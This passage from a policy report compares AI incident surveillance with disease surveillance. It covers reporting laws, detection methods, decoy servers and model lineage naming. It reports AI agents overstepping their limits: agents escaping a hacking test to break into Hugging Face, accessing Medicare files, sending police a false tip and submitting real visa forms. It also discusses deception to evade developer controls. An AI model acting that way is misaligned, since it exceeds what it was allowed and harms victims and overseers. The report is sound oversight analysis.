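None of the five would track derivatives. Suppose CAISI tests A and finds that it can help with a serious cyberattack. B, C and D probably inherit some of that ability, but CAISI would have no list of them, so it would not know how many dangerous models there are. It would also have no routine way to warn the people who use them.

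The proposals are strongest on testing and weakest on defining what counts as an incident, so two offices could each count incidents carefully and still produce figures that nobody can compare.

### A new agency or an existing one

Kraprayoon and colleagues compared several possible hosts for their office. BIS knows the companies that sell computing power. The AI Safety Institute belonged to a standards body that doesn't regulate anyone, so companies might have been more willing to talk to it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has long experience of sharing threat information with industry. The Department of Energy has secure laboratories, but its AI office was small. If no government office could do the job, an outside research organisation such as MITRE could. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests that the Frontier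 Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could be a single point of contact for security agencies. That would be quick to arrange, but the companies would then be running part of their own surveillance.

CAISI, the institute's successor, is now the obvious candidate because of its experience with testing. But no statute establishes it, so an administration could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. Rosen and Covino want Congress to authorise it by law and give it at least $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls its present funding precarious and proposes a larger version that would cost $155–275 million to set up and another $67–155 million a year to run. These sums are far above the $8 million for the BIS office because they pay for secure computers and specialist testers. An office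 that only sorts reports costs less, but it has to rely on what the companies tell it.

The American record on disease surveillance shows the risk of adding agencies without coordinating them. The Institute for Progress's *Mapping America's Biosurveillance* (2024) found the work spread across the health, defence, homeland security and energy departments, with smaller efforts in the Postal Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service. The government put about $700 million into early warning of pathogens in 2019, yet the country had no reliable national data on COVID-19 infections until well into the pandemic. Many programmes look for only one pathogen, so they can't detect a new one. Several agencies share responsibility for tracing a pathogen's origin, but in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found no national strategy for doing it.

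A single agency could still have gaps in its surveillance, since CDC has spread its own biosurveillance across several centres and offices. The Institute for Progress wants several layers of detection, because clinics, wastewater and intelligence reports reveal different things, and it blames the failure on poor integration. The same is probably true of AI. Energy officials understand nuclear weapons better than a new AI agency would, so there is little reason to move them. But one body needs a clear duty to combine everyone's data, and a shared set of model names for doing so. Hersman's centre would fill a gap in classified information, but without that duty it would only add to the number of separate bodies.

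Officials can also promote a programme before it exists. NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist* reported that the Health Secretary had cited a "Biothreat Radar Detection System" as a prime example of CDC's abilities, although people inside and outside the agency said it didn't seem to exist yet.

None of the five proposals would give the new body a standing power to withdraw a model, and the Belfer Center points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for incident reporting or for stopping a deployment. In public health, CDC tracks coronavirus variants, while FDA tells manufacturers which strain to put in the vaccine. A similar separation for AI may make people more willing to report, but it only works if some other body has clear authority to act. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that reviews with unknown standards and contested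 legal authority, like those of mid-2026, are unlikely to make anyone reliably safer.

### Secrecy and public data

Hersman has a good reason for secrecy. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator may need to know which steps real weapons programmes fail at, and publishing the test would reveal them. Criminals could even learn which model to download from the result alone. Under the plan, a small group of cleared experts would handle the sensitive material and release less sensitive versions to others.

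The government has already moved in this direction for cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 sets up classified assessments of models' hacking abilities and a process for selecting "trusted partners" who get early access to new models. Agencies run both internally. The same page includes a proposal for independent assessments and published selection criteria. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry about leaving the work to intelligence or military agencies, which they think are biased towards secrecy and central control. Developers and civil society groups would find it hard to challenge tests they couldn't see.

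Secrecy also makes it harder to warn everyone who works with a lineage, because people all over the world make derivatives of open models and nearly all of them lack an American security clearance. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in A and told only cleared staff at a few US companies, the developer of C would keep distributing C without knowing about the danger. CDC's data on variants are useful partly because outside scientists can download the sequences and check them.

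The agency could publish model names, parent models, outlines of test methods and numbers of incidents, while keeping the weapons knowledge behind a test secret. It could send a dangerous result first to the people able to prepare for it and publish it after a set delay, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. The delay would be less useful for open-weight models, because developers can't patch downloaded copies, but it would still give software makers time to fix the flaws that the model can find. Vaccines, stockpiles and other defences against biological threats take much longer to prepare, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins note.

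### Police, legal protection and privacy

A company that finds something dangerous in its own model may have good reasons to stay quiet. Hersman notes that sharing weapons-related findings can break export-control laws and lead to civil or criminal penalties. Leicht and Phillips-Robins imagine a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model, remembers how the government treated Mythos, and hesitates to tell anyone. They call this "governance by streetlight", because the government would deal only with what it happened to see.

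Voluntary reporting would also distort the data. If careful companies report every problem and careless ones report none, the careful companies' models will look the most dangerous. Surveillance therefore needs at least some mandatory reports. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes that the law require organisations to report certain incidents and let anyone report others. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* advises governments to consider mandatory reporting.

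Hersman proposes a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish companies that share information in good faith, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies that pool information may also be accused of colluding against competitors. To reduce that risk, the centre would combine anonymised data itself instead of having companies exchange it directly. However, a careless company could escape the consequences of its own negligence by reporting it. A narrower promise would be safer if it stopped regulators from using the report itself against the company but left them free to act on evidence they found elsewhere.

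Hersman would also separate the centre from law enforcement and bar officials from using shared data to punish anyone. That could go too far if these limits covered everyone named in the data. In the invoice fraud, the company hosting the agents might be innocent and the operator guilty. The centre could then know who sent the invoices and be unable to tell the police. For disease surveillance, the Institute for Progress instead suggests that CDC routinely share data with the FBI to help trace the source of an outbreak. Rules written in advance could let an AI agency protect the company that reports and still pass on evidence about an attacker.

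Privacy makes this harder. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs, and cites the National Counterterrorism Center as an example of how the law can protect information about Americans. Removing names protects people only partly, because a prompt can contain the victim's name, address and bank details. It also makes analysis harder, because without account details the centre couldn't tell whether the 300 agents on C and the 50 on F had the same operator. Companies could use a shared secret method to replace each account with a code, so that the centre could match accounts without learning whose they were. This would work only where a company hosts the agents, because no company sees the prompts when an operator runs an open model on private machines.

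### The burden on open-weight developers

Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that their plan would not burden innovation, because few companies would have to report and those companies could afford it. Both points hold, but only because the plan leaves out derivatives. At the daily rate that Hugging Face counted, Qwen gains roughly 70,000 derivatives a year, about 70 times the largest number of reports that the BIS office was meant to handle. Even at two hours each, reviewing Qwen's derivatives alone would take nearly 80 full-time staff, more than five times the size of the whole office.

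An agency would therefore have to examine a sample of models, as CDC does with swabs. It could put most of the burden on the developers of base models, who have the staff and computers for serious tests. It could ask everyone else for little more than the name of the parent model, so that someone who fine-tunes a model for a school project could comply without a lawyer.

Even this could heavily burden companies that release open weights. If the agency assumes that users will remove every safeguard, a model passes only if it is safe without them, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that this standard may be prohibitively high. They fear that officials with no prepared tests would ban open releases by American developers, or even the use of open models on American servers. A ban on American releases would not cover Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. An American agency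 would have to download and test Qwen's descendants itself to learn what they can do, and it could not count on Alibaba's help.

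## How an agency would learn of new models and incidents

Health agencies find cases in two ways. In passive surveillance, the agency waits for doctors, laboratories or others to report cases, as CDC does for notifiable diseases. In active surveillance, the agency looks for cases itself, as with the airport swab and wastewater samples that revealed BA.3.2 in the United States. Passive surveillance is cheap and can cover a whole country, but it relies on somebody recognising a case and reporting it. Active surveillance avoids that problem, but it finds only what the agency thought to look for.

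Epidemiologists judge both kinds by the same measures. Sensitivity is the share of all real incidents that the system detects. Timeliness is the time between an incident and the agency learning of it. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. If TP is the number of real incidents detected, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms, then

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

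PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose AI agents cause 100 serious incidents in a year, and an agency receives 50 alerts, 40 of which identify real incidents. Its sensitivity, the share of incidents it detects, is 40%, and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real, is 80%. If it then tells companies to report anything odd, it might receive 1,000 alerts, 90 of which identify real incidents. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but PPV falls to 9%, and the staff spend most of their time on false alarms. The agency can work out its PPV by investigating its alerts, but to work out its sensitivity it also has to estimate statistically how many incidents nobody reported.

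### What developers must report

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents, so three states have written their own. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act covers developers of the largest models, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

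| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same threshold | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
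| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed the code; the AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

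California and New York also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The American reports can be very short. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report contains the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items, and so does the Illinois law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The lists don't include the name of the model or its parent. A developer may well give the name in the statement, but an agency tracking a lineage would want a separate field for it.

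The European code requires much more. Kodama and Chen write that a report must include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages lets a company give a quick warning before it understands the incident, much as a doctor can report a suspected case before the laboratory result arrives.

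Derivatives mostly fall outside the American laws. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers people who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so somebody who fine-tunes a very large open model on one chip doesn't seem to qualify. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The New York governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party has modified its model. In the invented family, New York might therefore learn of an incident involving B from the developer of A, who may never have heard of B.

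Members of the public can also report incidents, which matters because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does. But the California and New York offices have to review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest. The public also learns little from the reports, because both states exempt them from public-records laws and promise only an annual summary without names. The California Office of Emergency Services has to deliver its first summary by 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

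Fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. Kodama and Chen put California's maximum at $1 million per violation. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's limits are the same. California and New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

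### Incidents that the laws leave out

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident even if all three state laws had been in force.

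The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is identical in the three states. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a catastrophe, such as one in which a model's cyberattack contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage

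The break-in at Hugging Face caused no deaths and limited financial damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena find every part of this definition open to dispute. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just used every available means of solving their task, without hiding anything. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. It is also hard to say how much one break-in that did little damage raises the risk of a catastrophe.

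A company in this position has to settle these questions before it reports, and the state can't easily disagree because it doesn't have the facts. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is backwards, since reports are meant to supply those facts. In epidemiological terms, the states have chosen a very high positive predictive value and accepted lower sensitivity in exchange. Almost every report they receive should be serious, but a state government would probably learn of 50 deaths even if no company reported them.

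*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives in July, would count theft of weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post whose writer is not a lawyer, interprets this to mean that any model's escape from its test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours. Such a rule would cover the Hugging Face attack. It could also produce many reports of minor escapes, so the agency would need staff to sort them.

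In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published a broader definition in voluntary federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near-misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. Near-misses are also likely to be more common than accidents, so an agency could find patterns in them sooner.

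This definition excludes anything the operator told the agent to do and anything an attacker made it do, for instance by hiding commands in a web page. That makes sense for studying loss of control, but it leaves out ordinary crime. In the invoice fraud, the operator instructed all 350 agents, so the fraud wouldn't count as a control incident. The state laws wouldn't cover it either unless it involved a frontier model and caused over $1 billion in damage. An agency that relied on these definitions could therefore miss the fraud even if it received every required report.

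### Where the delay comes from

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, gives the delay as 84 days. By comparison, the median wait for a coronavirus sequence during the Omicron wave was 15 days.

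The 84 days consist of the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to tell Australia. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, discovery took 44 days and notification 40. If it found out on 31 August, discovery took 74 days and notification 10. Discovery took longer in either case. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total to between 47 and 77 days. California's 15-day limit could have cut it to as few as 59 days, but would have changed nothing if OpenAI found out on 31 August.

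In Philadelphia, even more of the delay came before the incident was discovered. On 18 July, an Anthropic model undergoing tests sent a false tip to the city's police. TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, which runs to 28 September, and Hoefer reports that the company informed the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. A reporting deadline that started at discovery could have shortened the delay by only a few days.

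Anthropic disclosed another mistake in October. According to Hoefer, it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form, a visa application, on the State Department's website and submitted it incomplete. It did this 20 times. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates one application to May and 19 to August. If Anthropic had caught the first one promptly, it might have prevented the others.

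These incidents did little damage, but they suggest that an agency should worry at least as much about how companies monitor their own agents as about reporting deadlines. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, but do not require, that developers watch for unexpected activity, test whether their monitors work, set up channels for outsiders to report problems, and restrict the ways an agent could copy a model's weights.

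The victims could also detect more. TechRadar recommends that organisations keep a list of the agents they run, recording each agent's owner, permissions and underlying model, and that they store activity logs where no agent can alter them. Organisations also need to keep the logs long enough. One that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none from 18 June by the time OpenAI got in touch. But even good logs may not identify the model. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was from OpenAI.

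TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Its writer puts the true number of incidents at more than 80. Taken at face value, these figures imply a sensitivity (the share of incidents reported) of less than 38%. The calculation is unreliable because one account can describe several incidents, and the 20 visa applications could count as one incident or as 20. It also omits incidents that nobody noticed, so the real sensitivity could be lower.

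### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

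Within days, after the visa applications came to light, the task force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It described this as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News, relaying reports by Anadolu and Axios, notes that nobody explained how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident. The leaders then warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but again named no penalty.

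At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael took charge of designing a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

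Two days later, Clayton said in a television interview that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). This suggests that the earlier demand had no legal force of its own. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the President. The deadline is 12 February 2027 if the count starts at the October meeting, as Stan has it, or 1 February if it starts at the announcement.

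In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building its reporting system. By then, the Justice Department had set up its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". A company that discovers an incident may therefore expect its report to reach prosecutors. Hersman's plan would prevent this by barring officials from using shared data to punish anyone.

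A separate federal rule would require critical infrastructure operators hit by serious cyberattacks to report them within 72 hours, whoever or whatever carried them out. Congress set an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, but it was still under White House review in November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The rule could help an AI agency a great deal if the reporting form included a question about signs that an AI agent was involved.

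### Counting published models

An agency could start by looking for publicly listed models itself instead of waiting for reports. It could download Hugging Face's catalogue every night, compare it with the previous night's, and list the new entries along with the parent models they declare. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* showed that one research team can cover 1.86 million models in this way. Such a census would detect new models on the site quickly, and nearly every alert would concern a real model.

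The census's sensitivity is much lower for lineages. If over 60% of models document no parent, as Bin Adil and Aamir report, a search of declared parents places fewer than 40% of them in a family. Tests of the weights can recover some of the missing links. A census of Hugging Face also misses models published elsewhere. Hugging Face's count of Qwen's descendants is about half the number that Alibaba claims, so if both use the same definition, the census would miss about half of the largest family. The agency would also learn very little about danger from the census, because a developer who removes a model's safeguards has no obligation to disclose it.

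An agency could also find new models by searching scientific papers. Epoch AI, a research group, did this to build a database of biological AI models, such as programs that design proteins, released since September 2024. A keyword search of academic databases returned about 34,000 papers. Epoch AI used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. It used another to extract details from the rest, including whether each new model was a fine-tuned version of an older one. The resulting database contained 1,196 models. Researchers checked the 72 most notable by hand, along with every entry that reported safeguards.

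Epoch found that 253 of the models, about one in five, were fine-tuned from another model. The most common base model was ESM-2, which was trained on protein sequences and had 58 models fine-tuned from it. An agency that discovered a dangerous ability in ESM-2 would know to check those 58 first. Only 3.2% of all the models had any documented safeguards.

This method finds models that a search of download sites would miss, since only about 23% of the models in the database have open weights. It also finds models that the reporting laws don't cover. Epoch's estimates of the computing power used for biological models range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The top of that range is one-hundredth of the American threshold and one-tenth of the European one, and Epoch doubts that computing power is the main limit on these models.

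An agency that relied on papers would also miss some models and learn of others late. Epoch left out 165 papers because it would have had to buy them one by one. It usually had to use the publication date as the release date, so a model could have been in use for months before it appeared in the database. Above all, Epoch says it knows little about models that biotechnology and drug companies build for their own use. Those companies have commercial reasons not to publish, and a group trying to make a weapon would have stronger reasons to keep its work secret.

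### Looking for running agents

A census of files can't show which models are in use. To find AI agents in action, an agency could set up decoy servers, called honeypots, that look poorly protected but do no real work, so nobody has a legitimate reason to log in. Most visitors will be ordinary hacking scripts. To pick out the agents, the operator can leave a message asking visitors to reply with a certain phrase, which a language model may do but a script won't. Response times also help distinguish agents from people, who usually type more slowly.

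Agents may be very rare among the visitors, so even a fairly accurate test could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a network of decoys gets a million visits a month, 20 of them from AI agents, and the test detects 90% of agents but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other visitors. It would raise about 1,018 alerts, of which 18 would be real, a PPV of less than 2%. If the test wrongly flagged only one in every 100,000 other visitors, there would be about 28 alerts and the PPV would be 64%. An agency should therefore keep the rate of false alarms low by requiring several signs at once, even if that means missing some agents.

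Decoys attract only agents that break into unfamiliar machines. The agents that applied for visas and contacted the Philadelphia police would never have visited one. A decoy reveals only an agent's behaviour and internet address, which may not be enough to tell whether the agent runs on C or E. A capable agent might also recognise the trap and leave.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers, can see much more. They know who their customers are, how many chips each one uses and for how long. If a data-centre chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 116 days, which a cloud company could hardly overlook. But the fine-tuning run described earlier, which took 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, would keep one chip busy for about 44 hours and look like thousands of other small jobs in the company's records.

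The same records could help find agents already running. A self-replicating agent might open many accounts, pay with stolen cards and start the same program on each one. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on stolen accounts do similar things, so these signs would also produce false alarms. The company would often have to look inside a customer's program to learn what it was doing, which customers would resist for good reasons. An agency could limit the intrusion by asking only for counts of suspicious accounts at first, then seeking details if the counts rose sharply. It would still miss agents running on their operators' own machines.

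### Models that stay private

One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so no census could have listed it. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between public and private models to grow. Developers are likely to be the first users of their own best models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards than the versions they sell. The largest developers also have their own data centres, so outside cloud companies cannot see their training runs.

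For these models, governments depend mainly on what the developer tells them. California and New York require the largest developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, a company can disclose less by doing fewer of them or doing them badly. They also object that some states restrict how officials can share the information, so an important warning could stay in a state office that has no power to act on it.

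Employees are a useful check on developers. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 protects California staff who work on risk when they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General or federal authorities. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor's job is to check compliance with the law, which is narrower than looking for unknown models or incidents.

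Even these checks would not detect smaller private models. If the operator behind the invoice fraud made a new variant of C and ran it on computers in a spare room, there would be no published file, no paper and no cloud account. The victims would probably be the first outsiders to notice, and they would report a false invoice to their bank or the police without knowing that an AI had written it.

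## Naming model variants and ranking the danger they pose

An agency that finds a model has to name it, so that a report from a developer in California and a complaint from a bank in Ohio end up in the same file. It also has to decide how dangerous the model is. For SARS-CoV-2, scientists name the variants, and a separate body, the World Health Organization (WHO), ranks the danger they pose.

### Names for descent and ranks for danger

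Names such as BA.3.2 and XFG come from Pango, a system that scientists proposed in 2020. *A generalized lineage nomenclature for viral genomic epidemiology* (Colquhoun, Hinrichs and colleagues, 2026) restates its rules so that they can work for other viruses. Each dot in a name marks a step down the family tree. BA.2.75 is the 75th branch of BA.2 that the system's curators recognised. To keep names short, the curators replace the letters and first three numbers with new letters when a name would need a fourth number, so BJ.1 is short for BA.2.10.1.1. A virus with two parent lineages gets a new name that starts with X. XBB's name doesn't show that it came from BJ.1 and a branch of BA.2.75, so a database records the parents.

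Most mutated viruses don't get a name of their own. To get one, a new lineage must differ from its parent by at least one mutation, show signs of spreading in the community and have enough good genomes to study. It must also matter to public health, for example because it is growing quickly or has reached a new region. Curators then pick reference genomes that clearly belong to the lineage. The lineage consists of those genomes' most recent common ancestor and all its descendants, and software can assign other genomes to the lineage. Volunteers have defined thousands of lineages this way, from more than 17 million genomes. If new data show that a lineage no longer meets the criteria, the curators can withdraw its name, and nobody should use that name again.

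Colquhoun and colleagues advise against putting anything about a virus's behaviour into its name. WHO deals with behaviour separately, using three ranks defined in its *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023). A variant under monitoring usually has suspicious genetic changes and early signs of outgrowing other variants, but its effect on people is unclear. A variant of interest has changes that are known or predicted to matter, such as ones that help it evade antibodies. It is also outgrowing other variants in more than one region while cases rise, or having some other visible effect. A variant of concern meets those conditions and also causes worse disease, puts health services under severe strain or makes vaccines much less effective against severe illness. WHO's advisers must be at least moderately confident of this. The European Centre for Disease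 Prevention and Control (ECDC) also asks for stronger evidence of harmful changes at each rank, from weak to moderate or high, in its *SARS-CoV-2 variant classification criteria and recommended Member State actions*.

Each rank comes with tasks. A country that finds a variant under monitoring tells WHO and publishes the genomes. For a variant of interest, the country also investigates cases in the field and runs laboratory tests. For a variant of concern, WHO also reviews its own guidance.

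Genetic distance is a poor guide to a variant's danger, and an agency that ranked COVID-19 variants by it would have worried more about BA.3.2 than JN.1. Despite the many changes in BA.3.2's spike protein, WHO judged in December 2025 that it posed a low additional risk, according to Gavi's *8 things you need to know about BA.3.2*. JN.1's spike differs from BA.2.86's by a single change, according to WHO's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) variant data*. Shakya and colleagues think this change probably gave JN.1 the advantage that let it replace the previously dominant viruses.

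Spread alone is also a poor guide to danger. In early December 2025, XFG typically made up 70–80% of sequences in most regions, according to WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines*, yet WHO still classed it only as a variant under monitoring. Ranks change as evidence comes in, so a name that included the rank would have to change too, making older reports harder to match with newer ones.

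### What happened to malware names

Anti-virus researchers have tried to agree on names since 1991, when a committee of the Computer Anti-virus Researchers Organization (CARO) decided to group malware into families with similar code. Vesselin Bontchev, one of the committee's three members, explained in a 2005 paper why the confusion continued. One user ran several virus scanners, which reported the same virus as Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought these were five different viruses, and when she removed one and the others disappeared from the reports, she concluded that they were hiding.

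CARO's rules cover how to build a name, but not which name a particular program should have. Two companies can call the same virus Win32/MyDoom.BQ and Win32/MyDoom.ED without breaking the rules. The committee settled such cases by hand while there were fewer than about 10,000 known malicious programs. By 2005 there were nearly 250,000, and more than 5,000 new ones often appeared in a month. CARO also had no power over the companies, since it was only a group of friends. The format has lasted better than the agreement on names, and Microsoft's *Malware naming* uses it.

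In 2005, the US government's computer emergency team tried a different approach, run by the research organisation MITRE. Kuo and Beck (2005), in *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative*, explain that companies would keep their own names for malware and add a shared number, such as CME-24. A company that met a major new threat would send in a sample. A computer would issue a number, pass the sample to the other companies, then stop issuing numbers for two hours while the companies checked whether they had all found the same threat. Taking part was voluntary. eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005) reported that some analysts doubted the plan from the start, partly because it depended on the big anti-virus companies.

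CME didn't last long. Seltzer (2008), in *CME RIP*, counted 39 entries, the last from January 2007. People needed a common name most in the first hours of an outbreak, but MITRE couldn't decide whether a threat deserved a number until its scale was clear. Journalists also ignored the numbers, and CME-24 became famous as the KamaSutra worm. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME™)* attributes the scheme's end to attackers turning in late 2006 from worldwide outbreaks to smaller, targeted attacks. Both explanations are plausible. A scheme that numbered only large outbreaks had little to do once attackers stopped causing them. It couldn't easily expand to smaller threats, because the anti-virus company Kaspersky alone was receiving tens of thousands of new samples a day.

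Companies that track hacking groups have the same trouble. The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is also known as Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452. In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began matching their names in a shared table, and CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the two companies' analysts had already done this for more than 80 groups. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* stresses that the table is not a single naming standard. It requires less of companies than CARO did, since they can keep their own names, but somebody still has to establish that two names refer to the same people.

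An AI agency would face a similar naming problem, because anyone who uploads a model chooses its name and decides whether to declare a parent. The agency should probably issue its own numbers rather than try to control those names. Published models are easier to number than malware, because each one has a public page and a file from the first day. Seltzer credits the same feature for the success of MITRE's numbers for software flaws, which usually become public along with a description. A computer could give every new file a number within minutes, tie it to the file's hash, and list the names people use for the model. Specialists could work out the lineage later. Such a system could handle even the new Qwen derivatives that appear every day. Private models would still get their numbers late, usually after an incident.

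The specialists would need salaries. Pango relies largely on academic volunteers, and Colquhoun and colleagues note that no organisation exists to fund the work. Pango's designers expected at most about 200 active lineages, but the curators often handled several hundred in a single month.

### When a modified model counts as new

European law has to settle when a modified model counts as a new one, because the provider of a general-purpose model has legal duties, such as documenting how it was made. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another provider's model may become the provider of a new model if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. Officials judge this case by case, according to *European Commission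 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). They generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Consider the model of 27 billion weights described earlier, whose developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. A third of its training compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose that somebody removes its safeguards by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. By the 6ND rule, this takes

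6 × (27 × 10⁹) × 500,000 ≈ 8.1 × 10¹⁶ operations,

or one twenty-millionth of the threshold. One data-centre chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in less than 14 minutes. To cross the threshold, the modifier would have to use more than 10 trillion tokens.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists fixed thresholds: a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A fixed figure is useful when a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the parent took. But even the lower one is about 400,000 times what this fine-tune needs. Merging two models involves almost no training, so it would hardly ever reach any of these thresholds.

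The case-by-case test could still cover the fine-tune, since a model without safeguards may pose more systemic risk, but this seems unlikely to happen often. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and mentions only the compute threshold, so a hobbyist reading it would reasonably conclude that the duties didn't apply. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), changes by the original developer never create a new model. If A's developer released an update that refused far fewer dangerous requests, European law would still treat it as the same model.

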